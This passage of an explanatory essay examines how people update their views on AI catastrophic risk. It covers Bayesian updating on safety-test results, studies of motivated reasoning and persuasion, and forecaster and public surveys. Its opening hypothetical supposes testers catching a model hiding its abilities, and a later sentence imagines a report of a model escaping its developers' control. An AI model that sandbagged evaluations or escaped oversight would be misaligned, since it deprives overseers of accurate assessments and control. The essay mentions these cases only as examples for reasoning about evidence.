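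The same test could also have brought their estimates closer together. The factor of three would arise if, for example, testers had a 60% chance of catching a model hiding its abilities if catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. A clean result would then have probabilities of 40% and 80%, so it would halve the odds of catastrophe. The pair's estimates would fall to about 11% and 0.5%, narrowing the gap to less than 11 percentage points. An organiser who judges an exchange by whether the opponents end up closer is therefore partly judging what the test happened to find.

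Suppose the accelerationist distrusts the testers. If she is sure they would announce something alarming whatever they found, their report is equally likely either way, so the factor is 1 and she stays at 1%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that they would do this, the factor is (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or 1.33, and she moves to 1.3%. Any mistake she has made is about the testers, though an onlooker would think she was ignoring a frightening discovery.

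When testers lean towards alarm, a debater should discount their alarming results but give a clean result its full weight, because they would report a clean result only if they really had one. Treating the two results differently can be consistent, even though it looks like prejudice. A disagreement that persists after both sides have seen the same evidence therefore does not by itself prove that either side is biased.

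### Motivated reasoning and its critics

Psychologists have evidence of motivated reasoning, in which people judge facts by whether they like the conclusion. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave two conflicting studies of the death penalty to 48 students, half of them supporters and half opponents. Each group thought the study supporting its own side was better, and both said afterwards that they held their original view more strongly. The psychologists called this uneven judging "biased assimilation". Researchers later used a version of the experiment to test the technique of considering the opposite.

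The law professor Dan Kahan has suggested why people might reason this way. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose that person friends, so it is in their interest to believe what the group believes. Kahan calls this identity-protective reasoning. He and his colleagues reported an experiment in 2013 in which 1,111 Americans looked at a small table of invented results. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to help until one works out that 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the others.

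People who were good with numbers usually recognized this. Other participants saw similar figures about cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns. With those figures, being good with numbers helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics, so the most numerate people on the two sides disagreed most. If the same were true of AI, the best-informed debaters would be the hardest to persuade. But in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand looked for a link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample and found none.

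Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for the "backfire effect", in which a correction makes people believe a false claim more firmly. They tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, including the polarised issues where they most expected the effect, and reported in 2019 that none had backfired. The political scientist Alexander Coppock similarly reports in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* that supporters and opponents of a policy who receive the same persuasive information tend to move in the same direction by similar, small amounts. He and Andrew Guess also ran a larger version of the 1979 death penalty experiment, in which they randomly varied the evidence people saw, and found no sign that unwelcome studies hardened anyone's view. The students in the original experiment had only said how they thought their opinions had changed, which people are bad at judging.

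Coppock's finding gives organisers only limited encouragement, because parallel movement leaves opponents about as far apart as they began. It also doesn't show that people weigh evidence fairly, since someone who gives unwelcome evidence half the weight it deserves still moves in the right direction. And people can accept a fact without changing the opinion it was supposed to change. When Wood, Porter and two colleagues corrected a claim about crime that Donald Trump had made in 2016, his supporters tended to believe the correction but thought no less of him.

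Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook object to the way researchers detect motivated reasoning. Democrats and Republicans want different conclusions, but they also start with different beliefs. Even a person who doesn't want a particular conclusion should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts what they have good reason to believe. When a detector in Italy seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light in 2011, most physicists suspected the equipment, and engineers later found a loose cable. Researchers cannot distinguish this kind of caution from wishful thinking if they only compare how two parties judge the same study.

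Lord, Ross and Lepper had accepted part of this in 1979, when they argued that it is reasonable to judge a surprising study more harshly. They thought the students went wrong when they discounted evidence because of their beliefs and then treated the same evidence as a reason to hold those beliefs more firmly. An accelerationist may doubt a report that a model escaped its developers' control, but her doubt gives her no new reason to believe that models stay under control.

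Prior beliefs do not explain everything, however. Schwardmann and colleagues studied tournament debaters whose sides were assigned at random, so Tappin's objection does not apply to them. The two groups started with the same beliefs on average, yet their factual beliefs still moved apart. Wanting to win, or spending the preparation time on one side's arguments, was enough to cause this.

People with entrenched views may change them more when the evidence addresses their own reasons for holding them. Pennycook and Rand, with Thomas Costello, asked believers in conspiracy theories to explain what convinced them and then had them discuss it with a language model. According to *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20%, even among the deeply committed, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief in unrelated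 conspiracy theories fell too. Conspiracy theories are easier to argue against than views on AI, because the model could draw on many established facts, and there are no such facts about what a superintelligent machine would do. But a debater can still ask what evidence persuaded the other person and respond to it.

### Headlines and short readings about AI risk

In the Munk Debate, Melanie Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which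 worried them much more in any case.

This is the best evidence so far on messages about AI risk, since the researchers used large samples and registered their plans in advance. However, samples that large can detect changes too small to matter in a debate, and reading a headline is much weaker exposure than hearing an evening of argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result does not show whether warnings of extinction affect research funding or regulators' attention. Regulators have fixed budgets, so it is harder for them to work on two problems at once than for a newspaper reader to worry about both.

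Smaller studies report large effects, largely because of how they count them. *Paper Summary*, a post on communicating AI risk to the American and Dutch public, describes ten surveys of 50 people each. Between 26% and 64% of respondents raised their estimate of the risk, depending on the item they read or watched. The researchers counted any increase as an effect and grouped decreases with no change. By that rule, an item that made 30% of people raise their estimates and 30% lower them would score 30%, despite producing no net shift.

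In the pilot experiment reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Like the students in 1979, they were describing how they thought they had changed, and the material's purpose was obvious.

Field randomly gave each of the 111 AI experts in his survey one of four longer texts. Three were warnings: a summary of alignment fears by Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* news story that mentioned neither extinction nor artificial general intelligence. The experts rated the same nine statements before and after reading, and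 Field found no significant shift in their beliefs.

With about 28 people per reading, though, only a large effect would have stood out. The experts' answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale. The usual margin of error for the difference between two groups of that size is:

1.96 × 1.2 × √(1/28 + 1/28) ≈ 0.63

The true margin is probably somewhat smaller, because Field could compare each person's answers before and after the reading. But a quarter-point shift in the experts' answers, which would be a respectable effect for a few pages of text, could easily have gone unnoticed.

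Even a persuasive message may not lead people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and failure to see a connection to their own lives. The lead author works for a foundation that campaigns on AI, so the paper is partly advice from one campaigner to others.

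### The Harvard audience

People heard much more at the event with Nate Soares at Harvard in March 2026, which had about an hour of argument and questions. Around 180 people came, of whom 129 answered the survey before the event and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of the subject.

| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
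|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the talk, people who knew the subject well and newcomers gave similar estimates of the risk. Afterwards the newcomers' estimates were higher, so the talk created a disagreement in the audience.

Kahan's theory might suggest that the experts were defending a position. A simpler explanation is that they had already heard the arguments. An argument someone considered years ago is part of their present estimate, and counting it again would be a mistake. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have gained more from the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The experts' entire average change comes from two people, too few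 to choose between these explanations.

The survey had no control group, though little else could have changed people's minds about AI during that hour. But people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only at the end. Listeners who had just heard a lot of surprising material might well underestimate how much they had known beforehand, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are.

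Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. The second survey took place at the event, so it cannot show whether anyone was still more worried a month later.

### How forecasters responded to faster progress

Everyone who follows AI has seen the same few years of news, although researchers can't randomly expose some people to AI progress and not others. In a 2022 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the median date was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

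The wording of the question made about five times as much difference to the forecasts as a year of startling progress, which moved them by 13 years. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to take over every human occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, and the median answer was 2116. Anyone comparing forecasts before and after a debate should therefore keep the wording exactly the same.

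The best measurement of recent changes of mind is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked its regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, in which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture.

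| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Experts and superforecasters both moved up, and the gap between them fell from 0.36 of a level to 0.17 because the superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far. The public hardly moved, so its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Over nine months, about 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level.

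On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median forecast for when an AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had underestimated AI the most. The panels' membership differs, but this is still a considerable change for a group with a reputation for expecting little to happen.

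The forecasters may have needed to revise their estimates further. The median expert and superforecaster both thought that by the end of 2026, the longest task AI could complete with 80% success would be about three and a half hours long. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The convergence is about how much AI will matter. Two people can agree that it will matter as much as agriculture and still disagree about whether it will kill everyone. About 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts and 42% of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes its panel's answers, so some superforecasters may have moved towards the experts' views because they saw the experts' answers.

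Well-known forecasters have also tended to revise their dates in the same direction around the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks when named individuals expected artificial general intelligence. Most of their revisions in 2023 and 2024 were to earlier dates. In 2025 most were to later dates, and only Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier one. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date made it earlier.

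This resembles the parallel movement in Coppock's experiments, though it could also mean that forecasters copy one another. It also suggests a check that debaters can do without an opponent. People who update well should not be able to predict which way their views will change next, because if they expect next year's news to make them more worried, they should already be more worried today. A debater who has been surprised in the same direction four times in a row should probably move further in that direction before a fifth surprise.

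### Agreement about today, disagreement about 2030

In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about what would come next. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the details.

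| Answer | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows compare staff with employed Americans, and the last row compares them with Americans who use AI at work. When the economists put each person's answers into a model of the economy, the median American's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, compared with 17.1% for the median staff member.

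In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labour market. The last row of the table supports this conclusion. Someone who has seen a day's work reduced to two hours has more reason to expect further reductions.

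Other explanations fit too. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and staff may know about unreleased models or have a financial interest in believing that their product will transform the economy. Anthropic could separate some of these explanations by asking new employees the same questions on their first day and again a year later. If new employees already give the high answers on their first day, the job did not produce them.

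The 39% figure excludes people who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of the public sample, depending on the question. The share of all adults who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is therefore between 31% and 34%. The staff survey had no "don't know" option, though employees could skip a question.

Public opinion may also be changing. When the polling firm Morning Consult repeated the questions in September with 7,613 adults, 44% of those who gave an answer expected the discovery by 2030. That rise is too large to be sampling error, but it was the largest change on any question, and the growth rate implied by the median answer rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%.

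Showing these groups what AI can do today would probably not bring their views closer, since they already agree about that. A moderator would learn more by asking both sides what still prevents today's systems from making a Nobel-level discovery, and which of those obstacles they expect to be overcome by the end of next year.

### Choosing participants, sources and timing

Newcomers are the people most likely to change their minds at an event, so they should hear both cases on the same evening. If a general audience hears only one brilliant speaker, opinions will probably shift a lot, but this will mostly show that the speaker was good. Experts seldom change their minds in response to arguments they already know, so an event for them should offer new evidence or try to locate the disagreement. Given the expectations gap, it could be useful to pair someone who works at an AI company with someone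 who has watched a hospital or factory try to adopt its products, since each has seen something the other has not.

The choice of source can matter more than the strength of the evidence, because evidence that would otherwise triple a listener's odds on a claim leaves them unchanged if the listener distrusts whoever reported it. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*. The question was about who should make decisions, so people who distrust companies in that role might still believe their test results. But an organiser who relies on company data should expect part of the audience to discount it.

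Before the debate, each side can name the testers whose bad news it would accept. Evidence is also more convincing when it goes against the interests of whoever reports it. A company's admission that its own model failed a safety test should therefore count for more than a campaign group's claim that it did, and a clean result from alarmist testers should count in full for the same reason. A company's admission will not persuade accelerationists who suspect companies of exaggerating the danger to attract regulation. They would need to hear about the failure from someone who gains nothing from new rules.

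The best time to ask people what would change their minds is before the evidence arrives, when they cannot yet see how to explain it away. In a pilot by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would progress and how it would affect society if AI systems reached certain hypothetical results. Debaters could do the same with a safety test due in six months. The accelerationist might write that an alarming result from testers she trusts would raise her risk estimate from 1% to 3%. If that result comes and her estimate stays at 1%, she should explain why. Raising it to 3% would be all that the evidence requires of her, even though her opponent's estimate is now 43%.

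Organisers can also find out cheaply whether their event changed anyone's mind. If more people apply than the hall can hold, they can assign seats by lottery, then ask winners and losers the same questions the next day and again two months later.
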